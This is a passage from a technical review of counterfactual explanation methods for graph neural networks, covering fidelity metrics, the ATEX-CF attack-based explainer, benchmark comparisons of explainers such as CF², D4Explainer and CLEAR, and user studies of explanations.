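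Their results on Benzene suggest that errors can transfer. A molecule's true label in this dataset is easy to determine, because it depends only on whether the molecule contains a benzene ring. In the test with bond types, GDCE-I flipped about 474 out of 500 graphs, and about five of these flips failed to transfer. At least 143 of the counterfactuals were valid molecules. Bechtoldt and Bender found that 86.4% of the valid ones had gained or lost a benzene ring, so about 19 had not. Even if all five failures were among those 19, the surrogate gave the same wrong label to about 14 molecules.

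All of these errors occurred when GDCE-I was supposed to create a ring. The target model had classified every molecule in the test set correctly, but it classified the new molecules as "benzene" although they contained no benzene ring. If the new molecules count as close to the originals, they are adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition, yet the surrogate test labels most of them "non-adversarial".

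Freiesleben mentions earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer better between models when they are further from the decision boundary, so transfer may partly measure how far a counterfactual goes past the boundary. Transfer tests resemble the retraining tests used to measure robustness, which also favor larger changes. Both are useful for checking advice that must still work after the model is updated, but passing them is different from describing the current model accurately.

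A faithful counterfactual can also fail the test. Suppose the target model labels a molecule mutagenic if it contains an NO₂ group or a second group that occurs in only 0.5% of the training data. The surrogate could imitate the target model on nearly every molecule without learning about the rare group. If an explainer removed the rare group and flipped the target model's label, the flip would not transfer to the surrogate, even though it revealed one of the target model's rules.

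Someone debugging a model may want to find these differences. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples can show what a model has learned. He also describes a theory by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. If this theory is right, an adversarial example can reveal a general pattern in the model's predictions rather than an isolated error, which undermines the claim that adversarial examples explain little.

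An atom's type is normally encoded as a list with a 1 for its element and a 0 for every other element. UCExplainer can put several nonzero entries in one list, as if an atom were partly carbon and partly nitrogen. According to Bechtoldt and Bender, this fools the target model with inputs that were absent from its training data, so they converted each atom back to a single element before scoring. That conversion makes sense for a chemist, who cannot make a mixed atom, but a developer would want to know that the model accepts such atoms and gives confident answers about them.

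Limiting the search to realistic graphs can hide such weaknesses. In fraud detection, for example, a criminal might create a pattern of payments that no honest customer has ever produced. An explainer that proposes only typical payment networks would not reveal that this pattern gets past the bank's model. Realism and transfer are therefore more useful for explaining the general rules behind a prediction than for finding every way the model can fail.

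### Fidelity scores on unfamiliar graphs

Fidelity, the drop in the target model's confidence after the edits, has a related problem. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that deleting an explanation often leaves a graph unlike the training data. The target model may then lose confidence because of this mismatch rather than because the deleted edges mattered.

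The problem is worse for factual explanations, which the target model has to classify without the rest of the graph. In the MUTAG dataset, the NO₂ group that makes a molecule mutagenic has two edges, while an average molecule has about 20. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example where the embeddings of explanations for a toxic molecule are closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. It also finds that fidelity-based rankings of explainers are inconsistent across datasets.

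Zheng and colleagues propose deleting only a few of the explanation's edges at a time. Their robust version of fidelity is

robust fidelity = average of [p(y | G) − p(y | G without a random part of the explanation)]

Each edge of the explanation is removed with probability α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary fidelity, while α = 0 removes nothing, so the score is always zero. The experiments used α = 0.1 and averaged each score over 50 random samples. A matching score for sufficiency is computed by keeping the whole explanation and retaining each other edge with a probability of 90%.

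For example, suppose an explanation has two edges, and the model's confidence is 0.95 with both edges, 0.60 without either one and 0.10 without both. Ordinary fidelity is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. With α = 0.1, the chance of deleting exactly one edge is 18% and the chance of deleting both is 1%, so robust fidelity is 0.18 × 0.35 + 0.01 × 0.85 ≈ 0.07. A small value is not a problem as long as the scores rank explanations correctly.

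To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed between 0% and 90% of the edges from known motifs and added varying numbers of irrelevant edges. A good fidelity score should fall as the damage increases, which would give a rank correlation of −1.

| Dataset | GCN: fidelity | Robust fidelity | GIN: fidelity | Robust fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
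| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust fidelity ranked the explanations by damage almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases, while ordinary fidelity often correlated only weakly with it. But each correlation is computed from average scores at only six levels of damage, so a value of −1 means that the averages are in the right order, not that the score can reliably compare two individual explanations.

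The exception is the graph isomorphism network (GIN) on Tree-Grid, where both scores rose as the damage increased. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this GIN generalises poorly. If it doesn't rely on the grid motif, a score that disagrees with the motif may be correct. Their test assumes that the target model uses the planted motif, so it measures agreement with the intended explanation rather than faithfulness to the model.

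Deleting only a few edges also makes redundancy harder to detect. If the model in the two-edge example lost confidence only when both edges were deleted, robust fidelity would be less than 0.01, even though the explanation includes everything that matters. Neither version of fidelity accounts for the explanation's size, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation consisting of the whole graph gets the best possible score.

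The objection applies less directly to counterfactuals. A finding that deleting an edge flips the target model's label remains true even if the new graph is unfamiliar to the model, though it doesn't show that the edge was the reason for the original label. Deleting a single edge also usually changes the graph less than a test that removes a whole motif.

Another approach to the problem is to adapt the target model. *GInX-Eval* removes the explanations from the graphs and then fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the reduced graphs are no longer unfamiliar to it. But fine-tuning may teach the model a different rule, as retraining from scratch can.

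### ATEX-CF: using attacks to find counterfactuals

*ATEX-CF* (2026) combines adversarial attacks with counterfactual explanation to explain node classifications. Attacks on GNNs often add edges, while counterfactual explainers mostly delete them, so ATEX-CF uses an attack to find candidate edges to add.

The paper gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant in a synthetic social network. Approval requires an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so deleting edges cannot help her. Adding a connection to a billionaire would satisfy the rule but would be hard for her, whereas adding a connection to a peer is more feasible.

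*ATEX-CF* gives a more general reason why deletion can fail. Suppose a node's own features add 1 to the score for its current label, and each of its three neighbours also adds 1. The score is 4, and deleting every edge only lowers it to 1, so no deletion can flip the label. If each new edge to a node from another class subtracts 1.5, three additions lower the score from 4 to −0.5. This model leaves out how real GNNs rescale messages when a node gains neighbours.

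ATEX-CF works as follows:

1. List the existing edges near the target node as candidates for deletion.
2. Run GOttack, an existing attack, to find candidates for addition. It looks for nodes whose position in the network gives them a strong influence on the target node.
3. Give each candidate a number between −1 and 1, where a value above 0.5 adds the edge and a value below −0.5 deletes it. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent, allowing at most five edits by default.
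4. Remove any edit that the new label doesn't need.

The search minimises

loss = 1.5 × L_pred + 0.5 × L_dist + 0.5 × L_plau

L_pred rewards a change of label, L_dist counts the edits, and L_plau penalises implausible edits. L_plau adds up the relative change in each node's number of connections and the change in how often its neighbours are connected to each other.

The part of this penalty that depends on the number of connections can favour the less sensible edit. If Alice and a peer each have three connections, connecting them adds 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for each, or 0.50 in total before weighting. Connecting Alice to the billionaire instead adds only 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 if the billionaire already has 99 connections. The paper acknowledges that general measures like these cannot enforce rules specific to a domain, such as that a paper cannot cite one from the future.

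In tests on six datasets against nine other methods, ATEX-CF had the best average rank, and it came first or tied for first in 20 of 30 comparisons. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, it flipped 72% of labels with an average of 1.6 edits. C2Explainer flipped 61% with 2.0 edits, and the attacks GOttack and Nettack each flipped 53% with five. On Tree-Cycles, however, ATEX-CF flipped 58% of labels, compared with 74% for C2Explainer, though it made fewer edits.

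The comparison of edits is unfair to the attacks, because the attacks always used all five edits and did not remove unnecessary ones. The plausibility scores also favour ATEX-CF, because its loss optimises the same measure. Two other experiments are more informative. When random candidates for addition replaced GOttack's, ATEX-CF flipped 46% of labels on Cora instead of 69%. When a different experiment penalised additions too heavily for the method to use them, the share fell from 70% to 42%. The results suggest that additions help and that an attack is good at finding them.

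*ATEX-CF* also claims that the edges an attack adds tend to resemble a counterfactual explanation of the original prediction. The evidence for this is weak. The test compared the attack's edges with factual explanations of the graph after the attack, because most counterfactual explainers cannot add edges. Those factual explanations may include the new edges simply because the edges caused the new label.

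ATEX-CF gives some support to both views of whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. It is evidence that one search can serve both purposes, but it also shows that limits on size and plausibility can turn an attack's suggestions into smaller edits. Its main results don't show whether these edits are faithful, because they count flips on the target model without testing transfer. They also don't show how many counterfactuals are adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, because the paper's "misclassification rate" compares the model's predictions before and after the edits, not with the true label. The loan dataset would allow a direct check, since its approval rule is known. If the model approved Alice after an edit that left her with three connections, the new prediction would be wrong.

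## What comparisons under one protocol found

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a new explainer, whose developers chose the datasets, the target models and the settings for competing explainers. These choices can affect the results more than the explainer does. D4Explainer found no counterfactuals for the sentences in the Twitter dataset in Bechtoldt and Bender's tests, but it found one for 82% of them in a comparison that Villia and colleagues released in September 2026. The two teams prepared the dataset differently and trained their own target models.

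### Six explainers on eleven datasets

For graph classification, Villia and colleagues tested CF², which only deletes edges, and D4Explainer, RSGG-CE, GIST and GCFExplainer, which can also add them. For node classification, they tested CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and D4Explainer.

Four of the seven graph datasets are synthetic. BA-2Motifs and BA-3Motifs appeared in earlier sections. The four classes in BA-4Motifs are the cycle, the house, a four-node clique and a five-node clique. BA-2Motifs-3Classes is BA-2Motifs with one edge removed from the motif in a third of the graphs, which form a separate class. The three real datasets are BBBP, which contains molecules, and Twitter and Graph-SST5, which contain sentences.

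The baseline is the exhaustive search described earlier, which tries up to two deletions and two additions. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has 275 missing edges, so the number of combinations is

(1 + 25 + 300) × (1 + 275 + 37,675) = 326 × 37,951 ≈ 12.4 million

The first bracket is the number of ways to delete zero, one or two edges, and the second is the number of ways to add zero, one or two. The table gives each explainer's validity, with the average number of edits in brackets.

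| Dataset | Exhaustive | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100% (1.0) | 79% (5.1) | 88% (37) | 96% (8.5) | 57% (30) | 100% (4.3) |
| BA-2Motifs-3Classes | 100% (1.0) | 49% (1.8) | 100% (1.0) | 100% (8.4) | 73% (30) | 100% (1.4) |
| BA-3Motifs | 100% (1.3) | 68% (13) | 100% (8.4) | 76% (8.4) | 70% (31) | 100% (1.0) |
| BA-4Motifs | 100% (1.2) | 61% (6.8) | 100% (5.8) | 100% (4.3) | 79% (31) | 100% (1.0) |
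| BBBP | 65% (1.6) | 22% (2.1) | 90% (10) | 34% (4.7) | 38% (28) | 100% (17) |
| Twitter | 44% (1.4) | 1% (1.6) | 82% (8.2) | 38% (7.9) | 79% (32) | 100% (18) |
| Graph-SST5 | 54% (1.4) | 6% (2.2) | 86% (9.0) | 45% (8.7) | 80% (26) | 100% (17) |

On the synthetic datasets, no explainer had higher validity than the exhaustive search, and most made several times as many edits. On the real datasets, the search often ran out of time. Even at 10,000 predictions a second, trying all 12.4 million combinations would take over 20 minutes, and the search spent less than a minute per graph on average. The graphs where it failed may therefore still have a counterfactual within four edits.

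GCFExplainer's perfect validity is less impressive than it looks because the method draws on a pool of counterfactuals meant for the whole dataset, and the definition of validity doesn't limit how far they can be from the input. On the Twitter dataset, it made about 18 edits to graphs that have 20 edges on average. GIST made about 30 edits on most datasets, more than the number of edges in a typical graph.

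The table also favours explainers that offer several counterfactuals, because it counts only the best one. On BA-4Motifs, GCFExplainer's best counterfactual took one edit, but the first one it found took about 30. CF², RSGG-CE and GIST each return a single counterfactual, so they don't have this advantage.

On BA-3Motifs, the exhaustive search averaged 1.27 edits and GCFExplainer exactly 1, although both succeeded on every graph. But the search tries the smallest sets of edits first, so it should never need more edits than another explainer, as Villia and colleagues explain in their paper on DR-CFGNN. The difference may arise because GCFExplainer can also change nodes, while the count covers only edges.

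Some settings probably worsened the explainers' results. CF² ran with α = 0.7, which puts most of the weight on keeping the original label rather than changing it, whereas Kosan and colleagues set α to 0 for their counterfactual tests. RSGG-CE trained for 30 passes through the data, compared with 500 in its original evaluation.

Fidelity measures how far the target model's confidence in the original label falls when a method flips the label. On BBBP, the average drop was only 0.12 for RSGG-CE, compared with 0.85 for D4Explainer. BBBP has two classes, so RSGG-CE's flips must have left that confidence below 0.5, which means it started below 0.62 on average. RSGG-CE therefore succeeded mainly on molecules that the model was already unsure about, which validity does not show.

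The target models varied widely in accuracy. Villia and colleagues report test accuracies of 98% on BA-2Motifs, 82% on BBBP, 71% on Twitter and 51% on Graph-SST5, so a counterfactual for Graph-SST5 explains a prediction that is wrong about half the time. These figures come from the DR-CFGNN paper, which contains the same graph-classification results, so the models were presumably the same.

### Minimality and motif proximity

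Two further measures look at which edits an explainer makes. Motif proximity is the share of edits that touch at least one node of the planted motif:

motif proximity = (edits that touch the motif) / (all edits)

Minimality asks whether the edits were necessary. It takes every non-empty subset of the edits, applies that subset alone to the original graph, and counts how often the label stays the same:

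minimality = (subsets that keep the original label) / (all non-empty subsets)

Suppose an explainer makes three edits to a BA-2Motifs graph with a cycle. Edit a adds an edge across the cycle, edit b joins a cycle node to a distant node, and edit c deletes an edge far from the cycle. Edits a and b touch the motif, so motif proximity is 2/3. If only edit a affects the label, three of the seven non-empty subsets of edits ({b}, {c} and {b, c}) keep the label, so minimality is 3/7, or 0.43.

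Removing the two unnecessary edits leaves {a} as the only subset. Because {a} flips the label, the published formula lowers minimality to 0, the worst possible score. The score should rise instead, since the explanation is now the best possible.

The experiments must have used a different rule, because the exhaustive search scores 1 on BA-2Motifs, where all its explanations have one edit. In the node-classification results, CF-GNNExplainer's one-edit explanations for Tree-Cycles score 0.5, the value the formula would give if it also counted the empty subset. The minimality scores for graphs and for nodes are therefore not comparable.

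Minimality is also a poor measure of how many edits are unnecessary. If one edit changes the prediction by itself and nine others have no effect, about half of the subsets leave out the important edit, so the score is about 0.5. It would be about the same with 99 useless edits.

| Explainer | Motif proximity: BA-2Motifs | BA-4Motifs | Minimality: BA-2Motifs | BA-4Motifs | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
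| Exhaustive search | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Motif proximity needs a baseline, which the paper does not give. In a BA-2Motifs graph, 110 of the 300 pairs of nodes include a motif node, so adding or deleting the edge between a random pair would score 0.37. Deleting a random existing edge would score about 0.25, because six or seven of the 25 or 26 edges touch the motif. RSGG-CE and GIST score no better than random editing, although RSGG-CE flipped 96% of the labels.

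High validity with low motif proximity suggests that the label is changing for reasons unrelated to the rule that generated the data. The target model may never have learned the rule, or it may have learned it but respond unpredictably to unfamiliar graphs. Motif proximity alone isn't enough to determine which.

The exhaustive search shows why an edit chosen without insight can score well. It stops at the first small edit that changes the target model's prediction, so it automatically does well on validity, size and minimality, which depend only on the model's response. But 40% of its edits on BA-2Motifs left the motif untouched, which makes those edits adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition.

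On BA-2Motifs-3Classes, the exhaustive search's motif proximity was only 0.24, about what random deletion would produce. This would happen if the target model, which is 82% accurate on this dataset, changed its label after almost any deletion. The paper says that the exhaustive search generally has low motif proximity, but the search ranks first or second in its table on the other three datasets.

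### Small changes to the input

The DR-CFGNN paper also has a noise test that the September comparison leaves out. Villia and colleagues altered about 4% of each graph's edges and node features, reran the explainers, and compared the new edits with the original ones by Jaccard similarity. This test is stricter than the one in the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues, which compared whole counterfactual graphs.

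RSGG-CE scored between 0.04 and 0.07, so its edits were almost entirely different after a change that usually affected one edge or node. CF² scored between 0.30 and 0.83, and GCFExplainer scored at least 0.90 on six of the seven datasets. But when an explainer returns several counterfactuals, the score uses the most similar pair, which raises GCFExplainer's score.

### Node classification and running time

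The node-classification tests used BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and two citation networks, Cora and PubMed, where papers are labeled by topic. The comparison has no D4Explainer results for the citation networks.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer: validity | Edits | CF²: validity | Edits | D4Explainer: validity | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100% | 1.1 | 69% | 23 | 53% | 35 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39% | 1.0 | 35% | 4.7 | 100% | 1.3 |
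| Cora | 100% | 2.7 | 4% | 1.2 | – | – |
| PubMed | 100% | 2.3 | 88% | 6.6 | – | – |

CF-GNNExplainer, the oldest of the three, which can only delete edges, did best on every dataset except Tree-Cycles, probably because deletion cannot create a cycle, as in the XPlore experiments. The Tree-Cycles graph has 871 nodes, and if 511 of them form the usual nine-level binary tree, 41% of the nodes belong to cycles. CF-GNNExplainer's validity of 39% there is close to the most that deletion could achieve if the model follows the intended rule. Lucic and colleagues nevertheless reported 79% on their version of Tree-Cycles, so either the model or the mix of test nodes must have differed.

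The locations of the edits also differ from those originally reported. In Lucic and colleagues' experiments, at least 94% of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations for these two datasets stayed inside the motif. Villia and colleagues only require an edit to touch the motif, yet CF-GNNExplainer's motif proximity was 0.64 on BA-Shapes and 0.59 on Tree-Cycles.

Training times for graph classification vary enormously:

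| Explainer | BA-2Motifs | BBBP | Graph-SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSGG-CE | 0.6 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 14 seconds |
| CF² | 1.7 minutes | 10 minutes | 57 minutes |
| GIST | 1.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| GCFExplainer | 10 minutes | 75 minutes | 64 minutes |
| D4Explainer | 39 minutes | 5.4 hours | 31 hours |

D4Explainer thus needs a lot of computing time to get its strong results on real data, including about seven seconds to explain each graph after training. RSGG-CE's reported times look too short. Thirty passes through 800 graphs in batches of four make 6,000 updates, and the reported training time allows only a ten-thousandth of a second for each, so it may cover only part of the training.

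For CF² and GCFExplainer, the time per graph on each synthetic dataset is exactly the training time divided by 200. The two times probably measure the same computation, since neither method trains a model that it can reuse on new graphs.

The comparison also omits CLEAR and RCExplainer, the two best-known explainers that train once and reuse the result. Villia and colleagues also leave out their own method, DR-CFGNN, although they take the graph-classification figures and both new measures from the paper that introduced it. The preprint contains small errors, such as "BA-3Motifs-3Classes" for BA-2Motifs-3Classes in one table and five classes instead of four for BA-Shapes in one passage.

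### The GRETEL experiments and CLEAR

Prado-Romero and colleagues tested CLEAR earlier using GRETEL, their software library for testing graph explainers. They also tested CF², MEG, the molecule explainer MACCS, and two searches designed for brain networks, OBS and DDBS. Another method, DCE, returns the nearest graph in the dataset with a different label. The random baseline switches 5%, 10% or 15% of node pairs.

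They left out RCExplainer because its code depended on Huawei libraries available only in compiled form, and CF-GNNExplainer because it handles only node classification. The table gives validity, with the average distance from the original graph in brackets.

| Method | Tree-Cycles | Brain networks | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCE | 100% (50) | 100% (1,012) | 100% (28) |
| OBS | 96% (57) | 100% (10) | 0% (0) |
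| CLEAR | 53% (80) | 47% (1,740) | 87% (27,056) |
| CF² | 47% (32) | 46% (655) | 85% (26) |
| MEG | 53% (160) | Did not finish | 51% (269) |
| Random, 5% | 55% (92) | 0% (618) | 85% (31) |

Prado-Romero and colleagues conclude that random editing beats the published explainers in most of these scenarios. The distances suggest that several explainers were not working properly.

CF²'s average distance is almost exactly the average number of edges per graph in each dataset (31.5 in Tree-Cycles, 656 in the brain networks and 26 in BBBP), so it apparently deleted every edge. Deleting every edge removes all cycles, so on Tree-Cycles this would succeed only for graphs that had a cycle. CF²'s validity there, 47%, equals the share of graphs in the smaller class.

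CLEAR seems to have had the opposite problem. The Tree-Cycles graphs have 32 nodes and about 32 edges, so if a counterfactual differs by 80 edges, at least 48 of them must be additions. A graph with 32 nodes and 48 edges must contain a cycle. A typical CLEAR counterfactual could therefore flip the label of a tree but not of a cyclic graph, and CLEAR's validity of 53% matches the larger class's share of the graphs.

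CLEAR's distance of 27,056 on BBBP is impossible for a molecule with 24 atoms, which has only 276 pairs of atoms. The distance was so large because CLEAR's decoder was set to produce graphs with 269 nodes, which have 36,046 pairs. CLEAR also trained for only five passes on this dataset, compared with 600 on the other two. Prado-Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the short training may have hurt its results, and they did not tune any of the published methods.

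These figures are good evidence that CLEAR is hard to apply to new data with default settings, but they show little about how well it works after tuning. GNNX-BENCH, where CLEAR ran out of memory on three of six datasets, does not settle that question either. OBS had the strongest result in the table, needing only about 10 edits for a brain network.

### Whether people understand the model better

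None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps anyone. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 counterfactual methods for all kinds of data and reported that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users. The paper's body counts 25 of the 100, which is 21% of the 117 papers it surveyed. Only seven of the 100 had a user study that compared one method with another.

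Most of the user studies found that counterfactuals helped compared with no explanation, although some found that they took more mental effort than other kinds of explanation. Keane and colleagues also describe experiments by Maximilian Förster and colleagues in which people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features over those that changed only one. If this holds for graphs, the explanation with the fewest edits is not always the best one to show. The chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted likewise preferred the larger of two explanations.

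There is little evidence from users about graph counterfactuals. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed ten people ten cases each, drawn from predictions for papers in Cora. Each case consisted of the original graph, a small subgraph offered as an explanation, and two counterfactuals that each removed part of that subgraph. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the subgraph reproduced the prediction, how important each removed part seemed, and how far they accepted the explanation.

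Participants accepted explanations more readily when the subgraph alone led the model to a similar prediction. Among those explanations, acceptance rose further if removing a small part changed the prediction a lot. This supports combining factual and counterfactual explanations, as CF² does. But the 100 ratings for each question came from only ten people, so they are not independent, and the paper's very small p-values may overstate the evidence. Liu and colleagues warn that the part a counterfactual removes may not be the true cause of the prediction, even if it looks convincing.

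How a counterfactual is worded may matter as much as which edits it makes. Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, gave counterfactuals to language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and asked for explanations in plain English. The counterfactuals came from CF-GNNExplainer and from a variant that changes node features instead of edges. Automatic checks tested whether the text correctly identified the node, its new label, its features and its neighbours.

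Human raters found descriptions of feature changes clearer than those of edge changes. This is plausible, since a word missing from a paper is easier to picture than one missing citation among many. However, Giorgi and colleagues showed the raters only texts that had passed nearly all the automatic checks, so the ratings don't measure the clarity of what a typical user would receive.

*GraphXAIN* (2024) reports a somewhat larger study, but it tested written narratives about GNN predictions rather than counterfactuals. The 20 participants, who all worked in machine learning or data science, judged six examples on qualities such as satisfaction and convincingness. Chemists or loan applicants might judge the examples differently.

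All three studies collected opinions, and an explanation can be clear and convincing while misrepresenting the model. In a direct test, people would see counterfactuals for some graphs and then predict the model's label for new ones, while a control group would see only the original predictions. BA-2Motifs would be a convenient dataset to start with. People who see only edits that turn cycles into houses should learn to look at the motif, but would then mispredict the label whenever an edge elsewhere flips it.
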